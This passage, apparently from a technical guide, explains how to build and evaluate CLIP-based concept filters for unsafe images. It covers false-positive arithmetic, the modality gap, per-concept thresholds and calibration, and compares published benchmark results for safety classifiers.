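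Concept-based blocking might not work even on clear cases. Qu and colleagues found 58 hateful images, including swastika tattoos, that both Q16 and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that answers questions about pictures, had classified as safe. Classifiers did worst on hate, harassment and self-harm.

People also disagree about such pictures. Although the three annotators had read the policy's definitions, their agreement on the whole collection was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A list of phrases cannot be more exact than the policy it is based on. For these categories, a filter can reasonably look for visible signs, such as particular symbols, and pass the matches to a reviewer, because automatic blocking would remove the history book along with the tattoo.

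### What each added concept costs

Every blocked concept is another chance for a harmless image to match something. Suppose each of 17 concepts matches 0.1% of harmless images, independently of the others. An image passes only if it escapes all 17, so the false positive rate is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁷ ≈ 0.017, or 1.7%.

The same calculation gives 15% with the 158 keywords from *UnsafeBench* and 44% with *Latent Guard*'s 578 concepts. To keep the overall rate at 0.1% with 17 concepts, each concept could match only about 0.006% of harmless images, or one in 17,000. Measuring a rate that low would take a very large collection of harmless images.

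Real concepts are not independent. An image that resembles "nude" probably resembles "naked" too, and the filter can block it only once. If all 17 concepts matched exactly the same harmless images, the total would stay at 0.1%. If no image ever matched two, it would be 1.7%, almost the same as under independence, because chance overlaps are so rare at these low rates. In general,

false positive rate = sum of the concepts' separate rates / average number of concepts matched by a blocked harmless image.

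If blocked harmless images matched four concepts on average, the rate would be 1.7% / 4, or about 0.4%. Concepts do overlap in the Stable Diffusion checker. Rando and colleagues found that some of the harmless images it blocked matched "nsfw" along with "uncensored" or "18+".

The more a new concept overlaps with existing ones, the fewer additional images it blocks, both unsafe and harmless. If "naked" matches only images that "nude" already blocks, adding it changes nothing. A builder can measure a new concept's effect by running the filter on labelled images with and without it, then counting the additional unsafe and harmless images blocked. A phrase for a new category, such as "a bloody corpse", will usually add more of both than another synonym for nudity.

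### Adding harmless concepts

The rules so far ask only how close an image is to something forbidden. A filter can also store harmless concepts and compare the two:

score = highest cosine with a forbidden concept − highest cosine with a harmless concept

The filter blocks the image if the score exceeds a chosen margin. Suppose a photograph of a marble statue has a cosine similarity of 0.21 with "nude" and 0.25 with "a marble statue". A plain threshold of 0.19 on "nude" would block the photograph, but here the score is 0.21 − 0.25 = −0.04, so it passes.

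Subtracting one phrase's similarity from another's suits CLIP because its training depends only on differences between similarities. If a picture scores 0.03 higher with every phrase, the subtraction cancels the increase.

Adding a harmless concept can let unsafe images through, which adding a forbidden concept never does. With "a marble statue" on the harmless list, an explicit photograph taken in a sculpture gallery might pass. A builder therefore has to test each harmless concept on both unsafe and harmless images.

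*Zero-Shot Image Moderation in Google Ads* (Luo, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google system in which policy experts and a language model write descriptions of what an advertisement might show. The system finds existing images close to each description, and the experts use them to decide whether the policy forbids what it describes. The system then compares the descriptions with labelled advertisements. Forbidden descriptions that often match harmless advertisements are removed, as are harmless descriptions that often match violations.

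A new image counts as a violation if it matches more forbidden descriptions than harmless ones by a set margin, and as acceptable if it matches more harmless ones by that margin. An image that matches some descriptions but meets neither condition goes to a language model, then to a person if the model's answer is uncertain.

In a test on tobacco advertising, 90.8% of the images this method flagged were real violations, against 89.1% for Google's existing classifier. Of all the violations either found, this method caught 63.4% and Google's caught 48.2%. These shares add up to 111.6%, so both caught only about 12% of the violations, which is a good reason to run the two together. But cigarettes are easy to recognise, so the result is weak evidence of how well the method would work on hate or deception.

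The choice of harmless concepts matters too. *Latent Guard* was trained on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a man gets murdered" and "a man gets kissed". When Liu and colleagues left out the safe prompts, unsafe prompts with a synonym outscored safe ones in 61% of cases, down from 91% and hardly better than CLIP without extra training. This suggests harmless concepts should be close to the forbidden ones. For a nudity filter, "swimwear", "breastfeeding" and "a medical examination" would probably help more than "a landscape".

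*Disciplined Diffusion* compares a prompt with a group of the closest harmful and harmless examples instead of only the closest one of each. Zhang and colleagues pass the prompt's CLIP embedding through a small network trained on labelled prompts to move harmful and harmless ones apart. They find the 11 nearest stored examples of each kind and combine each group's similarities into one number. A second small network turns the two numbers into a safety score.

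For example, the nearest neighbour of the prompt "a man licking a woman's hair" is an explicit concept, because of the word "licking", so a rule based on the single closest match would flag the prompt. The method lets it through because the wider group of neighbours is less suspicious. But with 20 or more neighbours, the method started to include concepts that had little to do with the prompt.

It is hard to tell how much the groups themselves contribute, because the full system also blurs the suspect parts of the picture. In one test, it removed 92.8% of the exposed body parts that a detector found in images from adversarial prompts. It removed 83.2% without the first network, and 74.5% when it simply blocked the prompts it flagged. The ordinary Stable Diffusion checker removed 71.2% on the same kind of prompts. Yet elsewhere Zhang and colleagues report that their method flags 98% or 99%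 of such prompts, and blocking that many should have removed nearly all the nudity. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the case for comparing groups rests more on the reasoning than on these figures. The method also checks only prompts, so an image filter built the same way would need its own examples and tests.

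## Setting the thresholds

Each phrase on the list still needs a threshold. The Stable Diffusion checker's thresholds only work with its own list and CLIP model, so a builder who uses a different list or model has to find new thresholds using labelled images.

### Why 0.2 does not mean "20% similar"

The cosine similarity between CLIP image and text embeddings rarely exceeds 0.5. *MODEST-ALIGN* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) scored about 3.5 million image-caption pairs with ViT-B/32, a smaller CLIP model than the checker's, and no pair reached 0.5. In COCO, a set of photographs with human-written captions, the average was 0.305, and 87% of the pairs fell between 0.25 and 0.35.

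They treated scores below 0.35 as weak matches, which would make 92% of COCO's image-caption pairs weak. But people wrote those captions for those photographs, so a cosine of about 0.3 is more likely a typical score for a good match with this model.

A score of 0.3 also doesn't show that a text describes an image accurately. The captions in *FINEMATCH* (2024), a test set for spotting errors in captions, average between 0.30 and 0.35 even though they contain wrong details. *Delving into the Openness of CLIP* (2022) reports an average score of 0.20 between images and descriptions of categories. The scores for right and wrong categories overlapped heavily, and the right category scored higher than the best-scoring wrong one by a median of only 0.005.

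The scale has no fixed level because CLIP's training depends only on differences between similarities, as the formula for its penalty, or loss, shows. Take a batch of N images with vectors xᵢ and captions with vectors yᵢ, all of length 1. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, write the first half of the loss as

L(image→text) = −(1/N) Σᵢ log [ exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(xᵢ·yⱼ / τ) ]

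The second half, L(text→image), has the same form but compares each caption with all the images. The full loss is the average of the two. The temperature τ controls how strongly small differences count, and its learned value in CLIP is 0.01.

Now add a constant c to every similarity. The numerator becomes

exp((xᵢ·yᵢ + c) / τ) = exp(c/τ) × exp(xᵢ·yᵢ / τ)

Every term in the denominator gains the same factor, exp(c/τ), so the factor cancels and the loss stays the same. The second half works the same way.

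Suppose an image has a cosine of 0.30 with its own caption and 0.20 and 0.18 with two other captions. At a temperature of 0.01, the softmax gives its own caption a probability of 99.995%. Cosines of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.68 would give the same probability. Training therefore rewards the lead of 0.10, regardless of whether the match scores 0.30 or 0.80.

The low temperature also explains why useful thresholds lie so close together. A cosine similarity higher by 0.05 makes one caption about 150 times as probable as another, so CLIP can do well in training with differences of a few hundredths.

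### The modality gap

Liang and colleagues measured the modality gap, the separation between image and text vectors, on 5,000 COCO photographs and their captions. The average image vector and the average text vector were 0.82 apart, out of a maximum possible distance of 2.

Vectors of the same kind are much closer together than an image vector and a text vector. The average cosine was 0.47 between two photographs and 0.51 between two captions, even though most of these pairs were unrelated. A photograph is therefore usually closer to an unrelated photograph than to its own caption.

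These figures also give an estimate for unrelated photographs and captions. If m₁ is the average image vector and m₂ the average text vector, then

‖m₁ − m₂‖² = ‖m₁‖² + ‖m₂‖² − 2 m₁·m₂

Let m₁ be the mean of the normalized image embeddings and m₂ the mean of the normalized text embeddings. In a large sample, ‖m₁‖² is almost exactly the average cosine between two images, ‖m₂‖² is the average between two texts, and m₁·m₂ is the average between an image and a randomly chosen text. Since m₁·m₂ = (‖m₁‖² + ‖m₂‖² − ‖m₁ − m₂‖²) / 2, the average between an image and a random text is (0.47 + 0.51 − 0.82²) / 2, or about 0.15, assuming all three figures come from the same CLIP model.

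| Pair | Typical cosine |
|---|---|
| Two unrelated captions | 0.51 |
| Two unrelated photographs | 0.47 |
| A photograph and its own caption | 0.30 |
| A photograph and an unrelated caption | 0.15 |

On these figures, a threshold of 0.19 is about a quarter of the way from an unrelated caption to a good one. The comparison is rough, because the Stable Diffusion checker uses a larger model and mostly single words instead of captions, but it shows how narrow the usable range for a threshold is. In a prompt filter, which compares text with text, the same threshold would flag almost any prompt.

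Part of the gap between image and text vectors exists before training. Liang and colleagues found that a network with random weights maps all its inputs into a narrow cone, and that two such networks have different cones. Training then keeps the cones apart. When the researchers shifted CLIP's image and text vectors towards each other, the loss at a temperature of 0.01 increased.

In *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026) trained two copies of one network on images alone. The copies had identical starting weights and learned to match altered versions of the same handwritten digits. Their average vectors ended up 0.75 apart at a temperature of 0.01, but only 0.07 apart at 0.09.

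Their explanation is that no network ranks every pair correctly, so training also rewards making the mistakes smaller. When a wrong caption outscores the right one, the penalty at low temperatures is roughly the difference between the two scores divided by the temperature τ. At τ = 0.01, a difference of 0.20 gives a penalty of about 20, and a difference of 0.02 gives a penalty of about 2. The network can reduce these penalties by squeezing all similarities towards their average, which keeps matched pairs well below 1 and unmatched pairs above 0.

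Researchers still disagree about the main cause of the modality gap. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists rival explanations, including mismatched training pairs, too little training and biased data. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports that a gap remained after training in a simulation that excluded several of the suspected causes, and attributes the gap to the contrastive loss itself. Whatever the cause, anyone building a filter has to measure where the scores lie.

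### Why thresholds do not carry over to another encoder

The starting weights can change the size of the gap. Liang and colleagues trained two models from scratch with the same data and loss. The one with an ordinary random start ended with a gap of 1.30, and the one they adjusted to start with almost no gap ended with 0.75.

Published models also differ in how far apart they place images and text. *Human-Grounded Calibration for Long-Text Image—Text Congruence in Vision-Language Models* (Gambetti and Han, 2026) compares four encoders on the same images and descriptions. The squared distance between the average image and text vectors was 0.66 for CLIP's ViT-L/14 and 1.14 for LongCLIP, a version of ViT-L/14 that accepts longer texts. Switching from one to the other without changing the thresholds could make a filter block far too much or almost nothing.

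A threshold set as a share of the data is easier to transfer between encoders than a fixed cosine. LAION's cutoff of 0.28 for English captions, for instance, applied to ViT-B/32 scores. The most successful filters in *DataComp* (2023), a competition in selecting training data, used ViT-L/14 and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest scores. A builder can apply the same percentage rule to any encoder and calculate the cosine cutoff from the data. The equivalent for a content filter is to fix the share of harmless images that each concept may match.

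### Hubs and per-concept thresholds

In high-dimensional spaces, a few vectors tend to be among the nearest neighbours of very many others, which is called hubness. Researchers measure it by counting how often each item is a nearest neighbour and calculating how skewed the counts are. *Balance Act* (2023) found hubs across many datasets and search models, including CLIP.

A concept vector that is a hub scores fairly high with images of all kinds. If every concept had the same threshold, it would cause a large share of the false positives, whatever its phrase meant, so its threshold has to be higher than the others.

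It may seem that closing the modality gap would make the scores easier to use. Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026), in *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, tested this on ten image-classification datasets. They computed the gap vector g, the average image vector minus the average text vector, and moved images and texts towards each other by a fraction α of it. For an image x and a class with text vector t, the new score before rescaling is

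(x − αg)·(t + αg) = x·t + α x·g − α g·t − α²‖g‖²

The term −α g·t gives each class its own fixed bonus or penalty, regardless of what the image shows.

Small corrections improved accuracy on average, but larger ones reduced it, even as the gap kept shrinking. At the least accurate settings, 33,804 predictions that had been right became wrong. On average, 67% of a dataset's new errors went to five classes. Sato and colleagues call this prediction-level hubness because the concentration is in the model's final answers, not in lists of neighbours. Subtracting the bonus from each class's score spread the predictions out again and recovered part of the lost accuracy on most datasets.

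They limit their conclusions to classification, where the class with the highest score wins. A concept filter compares each concept's score only with that concept's threshold, so a fixed change to the scores is easy to undo. If a correction adds 0.02 to every score for "nude", raising that threshold by 0.02 restores the old decisions. But a builder who corrects the gap and keeps the old thresholds will make the filter stricter on some concepts and more lenient on others, without choosing which. The term α x·g varies from image to image, so no fixed threshold can cancel it.

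### Choosing a threshold from labelled images

The builder first collects images and has people label them harmless or unsafe. The harmless ones should come from the traffic the filter will handle and include plenty of near misses, such as swimwear for a nudity filter. If they are mostly landscapes, almost any threshold will look good. The unsafe ones should cover every concept on the list.

Before looking at any scores, the builder splits the images into two parts, one for choosing thresholds and one for checking them. Near-duplicates and images from the same prompt belong in the same part. Otherwise, some of the images used to check the thresholds will closely resemble those used to choose them.

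The builder next computes each image's cosine with each concept and draws two histograms per concept, one for harmless images and one for the unsafe images that the concept should catch. If the two histograms coincide, no threshold can separate the images, and the concept's phrase needs rewording. Usually the histograms partly overlap, so the builder moves the threshold through the overlap and records the false positive and false negative rates at each step. Plotting one rate against the other gives the trade-off curve.

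The supplement to *Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* reports a threshold sweep of this kind for HySAC, a CLIP-type model retrained to separate safe from unsafe content. HySAC scores an image by the length of its vector rather than by a cosine, so its thresholds don't apply to CLIP. The test set had 237 harmless images and 205 showing nudity, violence or firearms.

| Threshold | False positive rate | False negative rate |
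|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 53.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.52 | 43.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.53 | 16.5% | 6.8% |
| 0.54 | 3.6% | 23.1% |
| 0.55 | 2.0% | 38.4% |

Moving the threshold by 0.04 took the filter from missing no unsafe images to missing more than a third of them. Nearly all the useful thresholds lie between 0.52 and 0.54, so rounding to one decimal place would have been too coarse.

The published error rates are probably shares of the whole test set of 442 images, not of the unsafe or harmless images alone. A false negative rate of 0.2% would be less than half an image out of the 205 unsafe ones, but it matches one image out of 442. Similarly, 53.6% matches all 237 harmless images out of 442. If this reading is right, the threshold of 0.51 blocked every harmless image, and the threshold of 0.55 missed about 83% of the unsafe ones. The published accuracies do not fit either reading exactly, but in both, the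 higher threshold blocks fewer harmless images and misses more unsafe ones.

No point on the curve is best for everyone. The choice depends on how common unsafe images are and how much each error costs:

expected cost per image = u × FNR × M + (1 − u) × FPR × B

Here u is the share of images that are unsafe, FNR and FPR are the false negative and false positive rates, M is the harm from missing an unsafe image, and B is the harm from blocking a safe one. Only the ratio of M to B matters for choosing a threshold, so the builder doesn't have to estimate either value on its own.

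If 1% of images are unsafe, lowering HySAC's threshold from 0.55 to 0.54 would block about 10 more harmless images for each additional unsafe one caught. Lowering it from 0.54 to 0.53 would block another 70 to 80 harmless images per additional unsafe one, and lowering it from 0.53 to 0.52 would block another 350 to 410. The ranges cover both readings of the published rates. A threshold of 0.54 is the better choice for an operator who considers a miss 50 times as bad as a wrongful block, and 0.53 is better for one who considers it 200 times as bad. A children's drawing app and a tool for medical illustrators could reasonably use the same filter with different thresholds.

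Finally, the builder tests the chosen thresholds on the images set aside at the start. A threshold that performs best among many candidates usually does so partly by chance, so its error rates tend to be higher on new images. If the builder changes the thresholds after seeing these results, the next test needs new images, because the old ones have influenced the choice.

### Setting many thresholds together

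In a filter with 17 concepts, choosing the best threshold for each one separately can give a poor result, because the false positives add up.

One solution is to limit how many harmless images each concept can match. Suppose the builder has 100,000 harmless images and allows each concept to match 60 of them. For each concept, the builder sorts the images by cosine and sets the threshold just below the 60th-highest score. The 17 concepts together can then block at most 17 × 60 = 1,020 of these images, or 1.02%, and fewer if some images match more than one concept. This also handles hubs, since a concept that scores high with everything gets a high threshold.

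Setting a budget for blocked harmless images requires no unsafe images, which are hard to collect. The builder still needs some unsafe images to measure how many the filter misses. Those images also let the builder shift the budget between concepts, lowering the threshold where doing so catches the most additional unsafe images for each additional harmless one blocked.

Fitting 17 thresholds to a few hundred unsafe images can easily overfit. If only eight of the images show a concept, one unusual image can determine its threshold. For rare concepts, it is safer to base the threshold on how many harmless images the filter is allowed to block.

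### What the base rate does to the result

Most blocks can be wrong even when the false positive rate is low. Suppose a filter checks a million images, of which 1% are unsafe. Its false positive rate is 1.1%, and we assume a false negative rate of 20%.

| | Images | Blocked | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 10,000 | 8,000 | 2,000 |
| Harmless | 990,000 | 10,890 | 979,110 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 18,890 | 981,110 |

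About 58% of the blocked images (10,890 of 18,890) are harmless, even though the filter correctly passes almost 99% of harmless images, because harmless images outnumber unsafe ones 99 to 1.

The share of blocked images that are harmless depends on how common unsafe images are. With the same filter, 11% of blocked images would be harmless if 10% of all images were unsafe, and 93% would be harmless if 0.1% were unsafe. A user who complains that most blocks are wrong and a developer who reports a 1.1% false positive rate can therefore both be correct.

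In the original example, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.09%, with no more misses, for the harmless share of blocked images to drop to 10%. Raising the thresholds reduces false positives but lets more unsafe images through. If the histograms overlap too much, the builder needs better concepts or a second check on blocked images.

Test sets often hide this problem. In the HySAC test, 46% of the images were unsafe, far more than most services would see. The builder can measure the two error rates on such a set but has to recalculate what share of blocks are wrongful for real traffic.

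### Putting the scores on a common scale

Mean-centring and Platt scaling both make scores easier to compare between concepts, in different ways.

Mean-centring subtracts the average image vector from every image vector and the average text vector from every text vector. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it in *Closing the Modality Gap for Mixed Modality Search* to search mixed collections of texts and images. With ordinary CLIP, the query "Mountain Fuji" ranked an unrelated sentence above a picture of the mountain, because CLIP gives two texts a higher similarity score than a text and an image. Centring raised their measure of search quality by up to 26 percentage points, and it needs only one pass over the data to compute the averages.

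A filter compares only images with texts, so it doesn't have that particular problem. But centring could still help, as the formula for the new dot product shows:

(x − m₁)·(t − m₂) = x·t − m₁·t − x·m₂ + m₁·m₂

The term m₁·t is the concept's average similarity with all images, so subtracting it corrects for a phrase that scores high with every image. Subtracting x·m₂ likewise corrects for an image that scores high with every text. Suppose images average 0.13 with "nude" and 0.16 with "sex". A threshold of 0.19 is then 0.06 above average for "nude" but only 0.03 above for "sex". After centring, both concepts have the same average.

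Li and colleagues rescale the vectors after centring, which changes the scores again, so the builder has to reset every threshold. The averages also depend on which images and texts are used to compute them. Sato and colleagues found that centring changed classification accuracy by different amounts on different datasets, and they do not recommend it as a practical fix. Centring is worth using in a filter only if it gives a better trade-off curve on labelled images. Thresholds based on harmless budgets already remove the differences between concepts, though not those between images.

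Platt scaling converts a cosine s into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(as + b)))

The builder fits the numbers a and b to labelled images, separately for each concept. Gambetti and Han show how much this can change the scores. They asked 60 people how well descriptions fitted images and compared the answers with cosines from JinaCLIP, another CLIP-type model. The cosines had a correlation of 0.92 with people's ratings but differed from them by 0.32 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Platt scaling, fitted without the ratings, reduced the average error to 0.08, with a correlation of 0.93. The comparison covered only 25 image-text pairs, and some systematic error remained.

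Platt scaling cannot improve a concept's trade-off curve, because p always rises with s, so every threshold on the probability corresponds to a threshold on the cosine. It does let the builder work out the threshold from the base rate and how harmful each kind of error is.

Suppose half the images used for fitting were unsafe, and the fit gave a = 120 and b = −24 for "nude". An image with a cosine of 0.21 then has a 77% probability of being unsafe. But if only 1% of real traffic is unsafe, b has to change by ln(0.01/0.99), or about −4.6, and the same image's probability drops to about 3%.

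If missing an unsafe image is 50 times as bad as wrongly blocking a safe one, the filter should block an image when its probability of being unsafe exceeds 1/51, or about 2%. This corresponds to a cosine of about 0.206. If unsafe images became ten times as common, the cosine threshold would fall to about 0.186, even with the same encoder and phrase.

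## Measuring the error rates

Published tests of the Stable Diffusion checker give very different results. On one set of sexual images, only GPT-4V scored higher than the checker. On another set, the checker agreed with human labels 59% of the time. Much of the difference comes from the images, so a builder needs to know which images a test used before relying on its figures.

### What a fair test needs

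Almost any filter scores well on harmless images that are easy to classify. In *KidsNanny*, Panchal, Talsaniya and colleagues (2026) tested seven image classifiers, including their own product, on 11,685 pictures from PASS, a collection that contains no people. All seven correctly allowed about 99% of the pictures. They did far worse on harmless images returned by searches for sexual content. The published precision and recall imply that they wrongly blocked between 7% and 93% of these, depending on the classifier.

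Near misses therefore matter as much for testing a filter as for setting its thresholds. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety test for image generators, compares 500 images that people confirmed were harmful with 200 harmless ones of the same visual forms.

The test also needs enough harmless images. If a filter blocks none of n harmless images, its actual false positive rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. With 200 images that is 1.5%, and on a service where 1% of images are unsafe, a rate that high would make most blocks wrong. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless images with none blocked. It makes sense to use one large set drawn from ordinary traffic and a smaller set of near misses, and to report a false positive rate for each, because a single rate for both would depend mainly on how many near misses the builder included.

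A filter that will check both photographs and generated images needs to be tested on both, because many classifiers are better at one than the other. For this reason, Xu, Pan and colleagues (2025) labelled 650 real and 2,213 generated images by hand for *SafeVision*.

Labels from another classifier are cheaper than human labels but contain that classifier's mistakes. For *ShieldCLIP* (2026), three people judged each of 1,000 generated images, and the automatic labels matched the majority on only 81% of them. A filter that always agreed with the human majority would therefore have a measured accuracy of 81% against those automatic labels.

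A builder should also report the two error rates separately. In the hate category of *UnsafeBench*, Qu and colleagues found that Q16 wrongly blocked 16.6% of the harmless images and missed 30.6% of the hateful ones, while GPT-4V wrongly blocked 42.5% and missed 14.4%. Q16 has the better F1 score, 0.533 against 0.423, but an operator who mainly wants to avoid missing hateful images would choose GPT-4V. For pictures of people, a builder should also split the false positive rate by who is shown, as Leu and colleagues did in their audit.

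### UnsafeBench

The *UnsafeBench* dataset meets most of these requirements. It has 10,146 images, of which 5,060 are real and 5,086 are generated. Qu and colleagues dropped another 2,786 that were too blurred or unclear to judge. Because they found the images by searching for unsafe content, many of the harmless ones closely resemble unsafe ones.

Two annotators labelled each image independently, and a third settled disagreements. Their agreement score of 0.47 is a Fleiss' kappa:

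κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Here Pₒ is how often two annotators agree, and Pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. The annotators could choose "safe", "unsafe" or "not applicable". Based on the final counts of the three labels, Pₑ is about 0.37, so a kappa of 0.47 means that two annotators agreed about 66% of the time. Some of the disagreements were probably about the unclear images that Qu and colleagues later dropped, but some of a filter's apparent errors on this dataset will still be on images that people disagree about.

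The sexual category has 1,054 images, of which 683 are unsafe. These are the F1 scores, with a last row added for a program that blocks every image:

| Classifier | Real images | Generated images | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 | 0.847 |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 0.833 | 0.727 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 | 0.780 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 | 0.777 |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 0.692 | 0.815 | 0.757 |
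| LAION's trained head | 0.783 | 0.678 | 0.738 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 | 0.624 |
| Blocking every image | 0.817 | 0.757 | 0.786 |

GPT-4V, LLaVA and InstructBLIP are vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures. The Unsafe Diffusion classifier is a set of heads on CLIP, trained on 800 generated images.

A program that blocks everything has a recall of 1 and a precision of 683/1,054, or 0.648, which gives an F1 of 0.786. Only GPT-4V had a higher overall F1. The checker did slightly better than blocking everything on real images and slightly worse on generated ones.

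Very different filters can have the same F1, so that doesn't prove the checker is useless. With 683 unsafe and 371 harmless images, a checker that misses 35% of the unsafe images and blocks no harmless ones scores 0.785 and could be useful. A checker that blocks all the harmless images and misses only two of the unsafe ones gets the same score but could not be useful.

The checker's score is also lower on generated images partly because a smaller share of them are unsafe, 61% compared with about 69% of the real images. That difference alone would lower the score of a filter that blocked every image by 0.06, while the checker's score fell by 0.106. Some of the remaining drop may come from artistic styles and grid layouts, which Qu and colleagues found to be common among the generated images that classifiers got wrong.

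Panchal and colleagues ran newer classifiers on the same 1,054 images and reported precision and recall, from which both error rates follow:

| Classifier | F1 | Harmless images blocked | Unsafe images missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| KidsNanny (their own) | 0.862 | 33% | 11% |
| LlavaGuard | 0.846 | 25% | 17% |
| Freepik | 0.811 | 21% | 24% |
| ShieldGemma-2 | 0.767 | 93% | 6% |
| NudeNet | 0.760 | 51% | 22% |
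| AdamCodd | 0.739 | 29% | 32% |
| FalconsAI | 0.563 | 7% | 59% |

ShieldGemma-2, a safety model from Google, blocked 93% of the harmless images and 94% of the unsafe ones, so it hardly distinguished them in this test. Its F1 is still far above that of FalconsAI, which blocked few harmless images but missed most of the unsafe ones. When two thirds of a test set is unsafe, F1 favours filters that block a lot.

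These scores also depend on which version of each classifier the testers used and how they set it up. Panchal and colleagues note that ShieldGemma-2's developers reported an F1 of only 0.642 on the same category, and suggest that a different threshold or prompt could explain the gap. NudeNet scored 0.760 in this test but 0.624 in the earlier one. Qu and colleagues used its whole-image classifier, while Panchal and colleagues describe a version that locates body parts.

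The vision-language results from 2024 are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4V had the best F1 across all 11 categories, 0.709, but its single-prompt score ranged from 0.61 to 0.71 depending on the wording. Checking 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and cost about $20. LLaVA scored 0.549 overall and InstructBLIP 0.559, both slightly below the 0.570 that blocking every image would score.

*Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tested six newer models on 2,037 of the *UnsafeBench* images. The best, a safety model called PerceptGuard, scored 0.847, while the general-purpose Qwen3-Omni scored 0.233. Comparison with GPT-4V is rough because the sample is smaller, but the best dedicated safety models probably now outperform it.

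### Agreement on 400 generated images

The checker looked much worse in a 2026 comparison. Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*, needed an automatic judge for 82,880 images from seven generators, so they first compared three candidates with human labels. Two people labelled a random sample of 400 images as safe or unsafe and settled their disagreements by discussion. Their initial agreement was 0.786 on Cohen's kappa, the two-person counterpart of Fleiss' kappa. This is how often each candidate matched the final labels:

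| Classifier | Agreement with human labels |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's Moderation API | 89.2% |
| Unsafe Diffusion classifier | 73.5% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 59.0% |

A sample of 400 leaves a margin of about five percentage points either way for the checker, too little to change the order.

The prompts aimed at five kinds of unsafe content: sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political. The checker has concepts only for the first. A made-up example shows how much this can matter. Suppose the checker catches 80% of sexual images, no other unsafe images, and wrongly blocks 5% of harmless ones:

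| Type of image | Number | Checker is right |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 60 | 48 |
| Other unsafe | 140 | 0 |
| Harmless | 200 | 190 |
| Total | 400 | 238 |

The checker classifies 238 of 400 images correctly, or 59.5%. Excluding the 140 other unsafe images, all of which it gets wrong, would raise its accuracy to 238 of 260, or 91.5%, with the same thresholds. The lower figure is the relevant one for a service that bans violence and hate as well as nudity. If a service bans only nudity, most of the errors behind that figure are on images the service allows.

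The Unsafe Diffusion classifier has one trained head for each of the same five kinds of content. Its 14.5-point lead here probably comes largely from this wider coverage, since it scored slightly below the checker overall on the sexual images in *UnsafeBench*. However, it scored higher than the checker on generated sexual images (0.815 against 0.727), which would also help on a sample of only generated pictures.

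Agreement has the same weakness as accuracy. If 59% of the 400 images were harmless, a program that passed everything would match the checker's score. Some of the harmless images may also have been very easy to classify. In a separate test by Leng and colleagues, using 50 prompts from the message board 4chan, one of the seven generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, produced garbled pictures 80% of the time. The Moderation API passed nearly all the garbled pictures in that test. Such pictures raise the agreement of any classifier that passes them, but they don't test how it handles near misses.

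### A test on 442 mixed images

*Hyperbolic Safety-Aware Vision-Language Models* compares HySAC with five existing classifiers on the same 442 images as its threshold sweep. One of the five, listed as "CLIP-distance", uses the Stable Diffusion checker's 17 concepts. The last column comes from a separate test on 1,000 images of nudity.

| Classifier | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Nudity missed |
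|---|---|---|---|---|
| HySAC | 78.9% | 16.5% | 6.8% | 0.5% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 77.8% | 2.0% | 22.1% | 13.6% |
| Trained head on CLIP | 76.9% | 0.1% | 11.0% | 2.7% |
| NudeNet | 76.9% | 4.5% | 24.6% | 8.8% |
| NSFW-CNN | 66.5% | 4.5% | 35.9% | 14.7% |
| Q16 | 65.3% | 8.3% | 29.4% | 71.5% |

The first three columns cannot all be right. The trained head has lower rates of both errors than the checker, so its accuracy on the same images must be higher, but the table lists it as lower.

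The error rates are probably shares of all 442 images, as in the threshold sweep. If so, the checker blocked 9 of the 237 harmless images (3.8%) and missed about 98 of the 205 unsafe ones (48%). Under the usual definition of a miss rate, which counts only the unsafe images, it missed just 22% of them. The higher figure is more plausible because some of the unsafe images show violence or firearms, and the checker has no concepts for those.

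The false positive rate is not very informative under either interpretation, because all 237 harmless images came from PASS. That was the collection on which every classifier that Panchal and colleagues tested did well, and a checker with 17 sexual concepts should rarely block images such as landscapes.

The nudity test is easier to interpret. The checker missed 136 of 1,000 images of the kind it was built to catch, five times as many as the trained head did. The published false positive rate of 0.0% for every classifier is uninformative because the test had no harmless images. NudeNet's result may overstate its accuracy because its developers trained it on images from the same collection.

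### Four judges and no human labels

The researchers behind *No Safe Dose* had far more images but no human labels for them. They ran their four judges on 7.94 million generated images as well as the 1.5 million web photographs. This is the share that each judge flagged as unsafe:

| Judge | Web photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| LlamaGuard-3 | 3.38% | 12.76% |
| Stable Diffusion checker | 1.18% | 2.43% |
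| ShieldGemma-2 | 1.07% | 1.72% |
| LlavaGuard | 0.94% | 1.21% |
| At least one of the four | 6.1% | 15.7% |

A flag rate combines correct and incorrect flags, so it cannot show which judge is best. It does put an upper bound on the checker's false positive rate, which could not be much above 1.2% on these photographs even if every flagged one was harmless.

The judges mostly flagged different photographs. The four rates add up to 6.57%, which would be the share of photographs flagged if none had received more than one flag. The actual share was 6.1%, or 91,466 photographs, so only about 7,100 flags fell on photographs that another judge had already flagged. At least 92% of the flagged photographs therefore had only one flag. If the judges had flagged photographs at random at the same rates, the share would have been 6.43%, so the overlap was greater than chance, but still small.

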